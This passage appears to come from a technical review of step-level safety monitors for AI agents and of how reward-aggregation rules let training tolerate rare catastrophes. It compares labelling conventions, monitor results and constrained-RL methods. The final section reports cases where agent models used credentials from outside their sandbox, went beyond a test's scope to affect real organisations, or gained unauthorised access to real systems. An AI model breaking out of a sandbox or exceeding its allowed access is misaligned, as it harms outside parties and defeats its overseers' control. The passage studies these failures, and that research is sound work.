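They then compared several monitors on 72 held-out episodes, 38 of which contained a violation. A language model that judged each step with no memory of earlier ones caught 20 of the violations and raised false alarms in 13 of the 34 safe episodes. When it could also see the three most recent actions, it caught 22 and raised 16 false alarms, so the extra context mostly made it flag more episodes, whether or not they contained a violation. The researchers' own monitor uses the running record and the type of task to estimate how likely a violation is within the next few steps. It caught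 36 and raised four false alarms.

The type of task may explain most of that success. In the full set of 357 episodes, a monitor that flagged every communication and data-handling task, without checking any steps, would catch 97 per cent of violations and flag 12 per cent of safe episodes. On the held-out episodes, the researchers' monitor caught 95 per cent of violations and flagged 12 per cent of safe episodes. The researchers' monitor also tracks the agent with the same rules that produced most of the labels, while the language model had to infer what counted as a violation.

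The violation rates are uncertain too. The labelling rules detect that the agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether the email contained any of it. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the rate for communication tasks. Those tasks include client correspondence and meeting summaries, so the rules may have flagged some agents that did the task properly. The leak remains a sound counterexample to scoring steps in isolation, but these data don't show how often such leaks happen.

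### Where the labels put the blame

Anyone who labels the steps of a harmful episode has to decide where the harm began. Suppose an agent (1) searches a customer database, (2) reads emails that contain personal details, (3) saves the raw data in a report, (4) attaches the report to an email to an outside company and (5) sends it.

One convention is to blame the action that does the damage. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) use it in *DreamGuard*, a monitor that checks an agent's actions before they run. They mark the first hazard step, which is the earliest action that would cause concrete harm if carried out. An action that merely looks sensitive doesn't count. If the record doesn't show clearly where the harm began, they keep the episode's label but leave the episode out of their measures of timing.

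In *Agent MechSuits*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work with agents that type commands into a computer, and they too label as harmful only the steps that directly perform, write or trigger something unsafe. They acknowledge that labelling preparation as benign understates the risk, since creating an empty script looks harmless until a later step fills it with malicious code. But labelling every step of a malicious task as harmful would blur the difference between a bad request and a bad action, and a monitor trained on such labels would be less useful for deciding when to step in.

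Luo and colleagues also test whether a detector can recognise the step just before a harmful one, to capture some of the risk in preparation. Their benchmark has 194 tasks, but the held-out part yielded only 13 such steps for one model, 31 for another and none for a third. Weaker models often tried to do everything in a single command, which left no preparation to label.

*STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks three points instead of one. The signal is the first step where the risk is visible, the boundary is the step that breaks the policy, and the last preventable step is the latest point where intervening can still prevent the harm. In training, the monitor scores highest for letting the agent continue before the signal, asking a question between the signal and the boundary, and stopping the agent at or after the boundary. At the last preventable step, only stopping gets a positive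 score.

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) labels the episode so far, called a prefix, instead of the latest step. A prefix is unsafe if it already contains enough evidence that harm will follow, and potentially unsafe if it shows real risk without explicit harmful intent. Of the 75,180 examples, 30 per cent are potentially unsafe.

The table shows how the four conventions would probably apply to the five-step leak. Lin and colleagues appear twice because they also train their monitor on a risk target that assigns part of the blame to earlier steps. This target depends only on a step's distance from the hazard.

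| Convention | Search | Read | Save | Attach | Send |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, hazard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lin and colleagues, risk target | 0 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 1 | 1 |
| Luo and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gu and colleagues | continue | continue | ask | stop | stop |
| Xiong and colleagues | safe | potentially unsafe | potentially unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

If "ask", "stop" and "unsafe" count as 1 and "potentially unsafe" counts as 0.5, the highest badness is 1 in every row, while the mean ranges from 0.2 to 0.6. A worst-step verdict on this episode is therefore the same under all four conventions, but an average verdict can triple. The convention also affects which step counts as the bad one, so a scorer that flags the attachment is correct under one convention but a step early under another.

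Even people who use the same convention sometimes disagree. On three benchmarks that lacked step labels, two annotators working for Lin and colleagues picked the same first hazard step in 80 to 88 per cent of cases, and were within one step of each other in 90 to 95 per cent. A language model had labelled the steps first, which may have made the annotators agree more often.

Gu and colleagues had one language model propose the labels and another check them. They then tested whether the labels placed the last preventable step too early by comparing the share of unsafe episodes each monitor caught in time with the share it caught at all. For 12 of 14 monitors, the two shares differed by at most 2.3 percentage points. But the test would not detect labels that placed the step too late.

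With early labels, a monitor must also recognise risks before much evidence exists. When Xiong and colleagues gave their monitor only the first quarter of each episode, 28 per cent of attacks succeeded on average across three benchmarks, compared with 7 per cent when it had the whole episode. On the benchmark for long-term planning, the figures were 50 and 7.5 per cent.

### From step alarms back to a verdict

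Regardless of the labels, Gu et al. and Lin et al. both count an episode as unsafe if the monitor raises an alarm at any step. This worst-step rule makes false alarms more likely in longer episodes.

Lin and colleagues compensate by recording the highest risk score in each of a set of safe episodes and choosing a threshold that few of these maxima exceed. With 99 safe episodes and a target of flagging 5 per cent of safe episodes, the threshold would be the 95th lowest maximum. The monitor flagged 3.7 per cent of safe episodes on the kind of task used to set the threshold. With the same threshold, it flagged 29.4 per cent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, so a developer would need to set the threshold again for each new kind of task.

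A monitor can also perform worse when its users change the rule for turning its alarms into a verdict. Gu and colleagues tested two monitors designed to judge whole episodes, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent, and counted an episode as flagged if the monitor raised an alarm at any step. AgentDoG missed only 8 per cent of unsafe episodes but flagged 59 per cent of safe ones, while ShieldAgent missed 5 per cent and flagged 65 per cent. One likely reason is that a monitor built to give a single verdict can now raise a false alarm at every step.

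Some AI judges barely seem to use the steps. Gu and colleagues compiled 327 pairs of episodes, each with one unsafe and one safe episode of the same task. Before any special training, the small language model Qwen3-4B judged both episodes correctly in 36 per cent of pairs and flagged both as unsafe in 55 per cent, probably because it was reacting more to the task than to what the agent did. After training on step labels, it judged both episodes correctly in 75.5 per cent of pairs.

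### Testing a judge with one bad step

Pairs like these differ in many ways at once. To find a judge's actual rule, a developer can run a more controlled test by inserting one bad step into a good episode and measuring how far the verdict falls. The inserted step must leave the final result unchanged, as deleting the backup does. The table shows how far the verdict should fall under each rule when every other step scores 1. Episode lengths include the inserted steps, which come somewhere in the middle unless the table lists them as last.

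| Inserted step | Worst step | Average | Outcome only | Mean of worst and last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One catastrophic, 10 steps | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One catastrophic, 50 steps | 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two catastrophic, 10 steps | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One clumsy, 10 steps | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 |
| One catastrophic, placed last of 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |

A judge that follows the worst-step rule should stand out within a few pairs of episodes. It takes more pairs to distinguish an averaging judge from one that scores only the result. If the judge's marks vary by 0.2 between readings, detecting a fall of 0.1 requires about 63 pairs and a fall of 0.02 about 1,570, so short episodes, where the fall is larger, need far fewer pairs. Rules between the minimum and the mean, such as the p-norm, give intermediate falls.

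The rest of the episode must still make sense after a step is changed. If the agent deletes the backup in step 4 and restores a file from it in step 7, the judge may mark the episode down for the contradiction. Testing several kinds of bad step also helps, because a judge may fail any episode with a security breach but average everything else. The learner would then need a separate veto for breaches as well as a score for each step.

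Testing for the effect of combined steps requires a separate version of the test, with four copies of the same episode: one where the agent only reads a confidential file, one where it only sends an external email, one where it does both, and one where it does neither. If the judge gives a lower verdict only when the agent does both, no rule that combines separately scored steps describes that judge, and the learner has to score the episode so far instead of each step separately.

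## How much rare catastrophe each rule tolerates

Training can produce an agent that occasionally does something catastrophic even if the judge recognises every bad step and the reward uses exactly the rule the developer intended. This is because the agent may gain more reward from a habit that usually helps than it loses in the few episodes where the habit goes wrong.

Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of its twenty steps. It then learns to delete old files without checking them, which speeds up its work and raises every step's score to 0.85. But in a fraction q of episodes, one of the deleted files is the last copy of something important, and the step that deletes it scores 0.

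### When the habit pays

Under the averaging rule, an episode with the habit scores 0.85 if nothing goes wrong and 19 × 0.85 / 20 = 0.8075 if the agent destroys a last copy. Both scores are above 0.80, so the habit raises the expected score even at q = 1, when every episode contains a catastrophe.

Under the worst-step rule, a catastrophic episode scores 0, so the habit's average score is 0.85 · (1 − q). This is above 0.80 when q is below 5.9 per cent, or about one episode in 17.

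Under the outcome-only rule, how much catastrophe is tolerated depends on what the final check covers. Suppose the habit raises the pass rate from 60 to 66 per cent. If the check doesn't detect lost files, the habit increases expected reward at any q. If every catastrophic episode fails the check, it does so only when q is below 9.1 per cent.

The first two limits come from one calculation. Let g be the gain in an ordinary step's score (here 0.05), L the drop from the improved score to the catastrophe's score (here 0.85) and n the number of steps. The habit pays while

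q < n · g / L under the mean, and q < g / L under the minimum

In an episode of n steps, the mean tolerates n times as many catastrophes as the minimum, because averaging divides the loss from a single catastrophic step by n but leaves the gain, which occurs at every step, unchanged. With these numbers, the mean tolerates a catastrophe in every episode when episodes are longer than 17 steps.

Multiplying the step scores tolerates far more catastrophe than taking the minimum, even though it looks harsher. The habit raises each of twenty steps from 0.80 to 0.85, which more than triples the product in a clean episode, from 0.012 to 0.039. The habit therefore raises the average score until 70 per cent of episodes end in catastrophe.

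A developer can lower the limits by giving catastrophes a score far below zero.

| Rule | Catastrophe scores 0 | Catastrophe scores −100 | −100, with 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | any q | 0.99% | 5.0% |
| Minimum | 5.9% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Outcome only, harm not checked | any q | any q | any q |

Even a limit of 0.05 per cent allows up to 500 catastrophes in a million episodes before training discourages the habit. To lower the limit to one in a million, the catastrophe would have to score about −50,000 under the minimum and −1,000,000 under the mean. The right score also depends on how much the habit helps, which the developer may not know in advance. If the habit helps twice as much, the limit roughly doubles.

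These limits apply when the agent can't tell which deletion will be disastrous. If it can, training can discourage that deletion and keep the rest of the habit.

The minimum tolerates some disasters because training averages across episodes, whatever the rule does within them. Cheng and colleagues, who train on the lowest step score, write their objective as the expected value of that score, so many good episodes can offset a bad one. The veto from the section on repaired mistakes has the same weakness and, when combined with average quality, the same limit as the minimum, 5.9 per cent.

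A strict pass-or-fail rule that checks only for catastrophes would tolerate none. Ordinary steps scoring 0.80 and 0.85 would both pass, so the habit would gain nothing, and any q above zero would count against it. But such a rule gives the agent no reason to do the task well.

### Penalties that normalisation shrinks

Large penalties can also have much less effect in group training. GRPO, the group method from the first section, divides by the group's standard deviation, which an extreme verdict increases. In a group of eight, a single catastrophe therefore can't score below −2.65 after normalisation, whether the developer set its penalty at −100 or −1,000,000.

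Suppose four of the eight attempts use the habit, the reward is the minimum, and scores don't vary for any other reason. In a group without a catastrophe, attempts with the habit get +1 and the others get −1. In a group with one catastrophe, the catastrophic attempt gets −2.65 and the other seven, including three that used the habit, get about +0.38 each. Averaged over many groups, training favours the habit until q reaches about 25 per cent. Without the division, a penalty of −100 would lower this limit to 0.05 per cent.

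Ordinary variation in the scores makes the habit's advantage harder to see, which lowers the limit to roughly 12 per cent if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. That is still more than 200 times the intended limit. Cheng and colleagues compare each solution with the average of the others and don't divide by the spread, so a penalty in their method would keep its size. However, one catastrophe could then dominate an entire update.

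### Training on the worst episodes

The minimum picks out the worst step of an episode. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, does something similar across episodes, by averaging only the worst share α of them. For verdicts V, it is

CVaR = max over c of [ c − E(max(c − V, 0)) / α ]

where E is the average over episodes. The best c is the verdict that separates the worst α from the rest.

Suppose the habit causes a catastrophe in 1 per cent of episodes, the rule is the minimum and α is 5 per cent. The habit raises the plain average to 0.99 × 0.85 = 0.84, so training on the average encourages it. But catastrophes make up a fifth of the worst 5 per cent of episodes, so the habit lowers the CVaR from 0.80 to 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68, and training on the CVaR discourages it.

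| Rule and catastrophe score | Limit on q, all episodes | Limit on q, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, 0 | any q | any q |
| Minimum, 0 | 5.9% | 0.29% |
| Mean, −100 | 0.99% | 0.05% |
| Minimum, −100 | 0.05% | 0.0025% |

Wherever there is a limit, CVaR multiplies it by α. It can't help in the first row, because an averaged verdict of 0.8075 is better than 0.80 even among the worst episodes. To prevent rare disasters, a developer therefore needs both a rule that gives catastrophic episodes low scores and a training method that gives bad episodes extra weight.

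CVaR also helps little when episodes are scored only as pass or fail. If an agent fails 40 per cent of its tasks, the worst 5 per cent of episodes are all failures with or without the habit, so the CVaR is 0 either way. Each estimate is also noisier because it uses only a twentieth of the episodes.

### Limits instead of penalties

A penalty fixes the price of a catastrophe and leaves its frequency to training. Safe reinforcement learning usually does the reverse. It gives each episode a cost C, separate from its reward R, and sets a limit d on the average cost:

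maximise E(R) subject to E(C) ≤ d

Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. The usual method maximises R − λC and adjusts the weight λ during training, so the developer doesn't have to guess it. The method raises λ while the average C is above d and lowers it otherwise. If C is 1 for episodes with a catastrophe and 0 for others, then under the averaging rule λ must be about 5 to make the habit unattractive when q is 1 per cent, and about 50 when q is 0.1 per cent.

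The limit still permits some catastrophes. If d is 0.1 per cent and the habit causes a catastrophe in 1 per cent of the episodes that use it, the agent can use the habit in a tenth of its episodes and stay within the limit. Training will push it to do so if the habit raises the reward.

A limit on average cost can also hide very bad episodes when costs come in degrees. An average of 25 is compatible with nine episodes in ten costing nothing and the tenth costing 250. The alternative is to limit the probability that an episode contains any violation at all. With hᵢ equal to 1 if step i is a violation and 0 otherwise, the condition is

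E[ min(1 − h₁, 1 − h₂, …, 1 − hₙ) ] ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the share of episodes that may contain a violation. The expression inside the brackets is the worst-step rule in its strict form, used as a limit instead of a reward. Better work on ordinary steps can't buy violations beyond δ, as it can when both go into one score.

When C is 1 or 0 for a whole episode, the two limits are the same. When C counts violations, a limit on the average count is stricter, because an episode with five violations adds five times as much to the average as an episode with one.

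### Learning the limit from verdicts on episodes

All these methods need to know which episodes, and preferably which steps, were unsafe. Several groups have tried to learn this from a single safety label per episode.

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, use the worst-step rule directly. Their evaluator marks a stretch of behaviour as unsafe if any step in it was unsafe. The learner gives every step the label of its stretch, much as Doran and Ray did with items and groups. It then counts a kind of step as unsafe if it occurs more often in unsafe stretches than in safe ones. With enough data and correct labels, the learner flags every unsafe step, along with some harmless ones that often appear beside them.

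The errors therefore favour caution. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy that stays within the limit under the learned costs also stays within it under the true costs, provided the labelled data cover every situation and action.

The tests of the method used simulated robots, and a program supplied the labels. The table covers six tasks with one label per episode and a limit of zero violations. It compares the method with a standard one that is given the true cost of every step.

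| Task | Steps in violation, true costs known | Steps in violation, learned from labels | Return compared with true costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 0.40% | 1.90% | 80% |
| Car Circle | 0.84% | 0.54% | 65% |
| Blocked Swimmer | 3.91% | 0.01% | 71% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.42% | 0.06% | 76% |
| Hopper | 0.19% | 0.29% | 83% |
| Walker2d | 0.16% | 0.05% | 94% |

Compared with known costs, the learned costs gave fewer violations on four of the six tasks and lower returns on all of them, as expected from an overcautious learner. The comparison slightly favors known costs, because their figures come from the best run, while those for learned costs are averages over six runs. On Car Circle, Chirra and colleagues raised returns by loosening the limit slightly, but the guarantee may then no longer hold.

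These percentages are shares of steps, but for rare catastrophes the relevant measure is the share of episodes with at least one violation. At 0.06 per cent, an episode of 1,000 steps contains 0.6 violations on average. If violations occurred independently, about 45 per cent of such episodes would contain at least one. When a robot drifts over a boundary, its violations probably come in clusters, so the true share is likely to be lower, but it can't be calculated from these percentages.

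An untrained policy in the driving tasks was so dangerous that the evaluator would have rejected every long stretch. One label per episode therefore wasn't enough, and the researchers collected a label for each step instead.

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) instead limits the share of unacceptable episodes. Its network gives each step a factor fₜ between 0 and 1, which is near 1 if the step is harmless. The product f₁ · … · f_T is the predicted probability that the episode has stayed acceptable. The network learns from accept-or-reject labels on whole episodes or their opening parts. It also keeps a memory of earlier steps, so it can learn limits that an episode crosses only gradually.

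The policy has to keep the average of this product above d, which they set at 0.9. Standard methods need costs that add up, so Low and colleagues use −ln fₜ as the cost of step t and require

E[ −ln f₁ − ln f₂ − … − ln f_T ] ≤ −ln d

This condition is stricter than the original one, because the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms. For d = 0.9, the average cost per episode can be at most −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, and the cost of a single step is capped at 7. If each unacceptable episode contains one step at the cap and no other cost, only about 1.5 per cent of episodes can be unacceptable, although d = 0.9 nominally allows 10 per cent.

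In their main tests, a program accepted an episode if its hidden total cost was at most 25. The learner was given neither the costs nor this limit. With about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled episodes, its policies ended with an average cost below 25 on all eight tasks in the main comparison. A simpler method given the same information achieved this on three tasks, with 6,000 or 12,000 labels. The method of Chirra and colleagues, which was given the limit, achieved it on seven. On five of those, its average cost was below 6, another sign of its caution.

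Low and colleagues' goal was stricter than keeping the average cost below 25. On one task the average was 24.1, so many episodes probably exceeded 25. Even a standard method that knew the true costs ended above the limit on three of the eight tasks, which they attribute to its tendency to oscillate around that limit.

Both methods collect new episodes during training, so the agent commits violations while it learns. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed collection of 5,000 episodes per task. A supervisor stops an episode at its first unsafe moment, and a network then divides the episode's cost of 1 among its steps, as *RUDDER* divides a return. For example, a driver who follows too closely gets part of the cost before coming dangerously near the next car. The step costs still add up to the episode's cost,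 so the limit on the average stays the same.

Violations fell roughly fivefold in simulated highway driving and robot control, with no statistically significant loss of return. For each setting, the researchers tested whichever of three policies had the fewest violations, which makes the result look somewhat better than it is. They also warn that the network finds situations that tend to precede violations, not necessarily the actions that cause them. Each test used 1,000 episodes, which is enough to establish a fivefold drop, but a policy with no violations in that many episodes could still have a true rate of up to 0.3 per cent.

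Labels on single steps allow a stronger guarantee. Between episodes, the algorithm in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2022) selects pairs of situation and action to be labeled, and it never takes an unsafe action, even during training. The guarantee holds only if the learner's set of candidate safety rules includes the true one. A learner that gets only episode verdicts can't match this in general, because it may find out that an action is unsafe only after the agent has taken it.

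### Disasters that training never samples

A penalty, risk measure or limit can respond only to catastrophes that occur in the data. This table gives the chance that a training run contains no catastrophes.

| Catastrophes per episode | 1,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes | 100,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% | almost none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

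Suppose the risky habit causes a catastrophe in 1 of 10,000 episodes, and the developer, using the minimum rule, scores each catastrophe at −1,000. The expected loss per episode is 0.1, twice the gain of 0.05, so the habit should lower the agent's average score. But in 90 per cent of training runs with 1,000 episodes, the catastrophe never happens and the agent learns the habit as if it were harmless. Over a million episodes of use, the habit would cause about 100 catastrophes.

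Longer training helps less than the table suggests. Cheng and colleagues use 512 solutions per update, so only about one update in twenty would contain a catastrophe of this kind. The other nineteen would strengthen the habit, and the rare update would have to outweigh them all, which is difficult if normalisation has shrunk the penalty.

A more promising approach is to score the reckless decision instead of its consequences. Suppose the agent deletes a file without checking in 1 of every 100 episodes, and 1 in 100 of those files is a last copy. The loss occurs in about 1 of 10,000 episodes, but the unchecked deletion occurs in about 100 of them. If the judge gives every unchecked deletion a low score, the agent can learn from those scores. The developer can also put many last copies in the training environment, so that unchecked deletions do damage more often. Both methods require someone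 to anticipate the danger.

The judge may also miss the harm when it does occur. If the judge notices a fraction r of catastrophes and treats the rest as ordinary steps, the highest tolerable q rises by a factor of 1/r. A judge who notices half of them raises the minimum's limit from 5.9 to 11.8 per cent. This is a realistic worry, since Fan and colleagues found that language models tend to label too many agent steps as correct. Training can make the problem worse, because it penalises the agent only for the catastrophes the judge notices, so those become rarer.

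### How often agents take severe actions

Public figures on severe actions mostly come from tests designed to provoke such actions. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 after testing it in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the agent. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. These figures don't show which aggregation rule, if any, caused the drop, since the two models may differ in many other ways.

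In the example above, a habit that led to a catastrophe in 3.1 per cent of episodes would still increase the expected reward if the reward were the minimum and a catastrophe scored 0, but not if a catastrophe scored −100. Using a credential from outside a sandbox isn't necessarily a catastrophe, though, and an agent in ordinary use seldom has such a tempting opportunity.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations outside it. That is 21 per cent, with an uncertainty range of about 11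 to 35 per cent if the runs were independent.

Rates in large collections of records are much lower, but they depend on what one counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. In each case, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 records in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The fourth was in a set of records with internet access that this search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million records found nothing else as severe.

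Three cases in 141,000 records is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is a poor measure of how likely the models are to break into something when they can, because in most of those records they probably had no chance to. A useful rate would be calculated only from episodes in which a severe action was possible.

The failure rate also depends on whether it is counted per response or per episode. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that certain unwanted actions, aimed at completing the user's task, occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. If a completion is a single response and the actions occur independently, then at a rate of 0.01 per cent, about 0.6 per cent of 64-response episodes would contain at least one such action.
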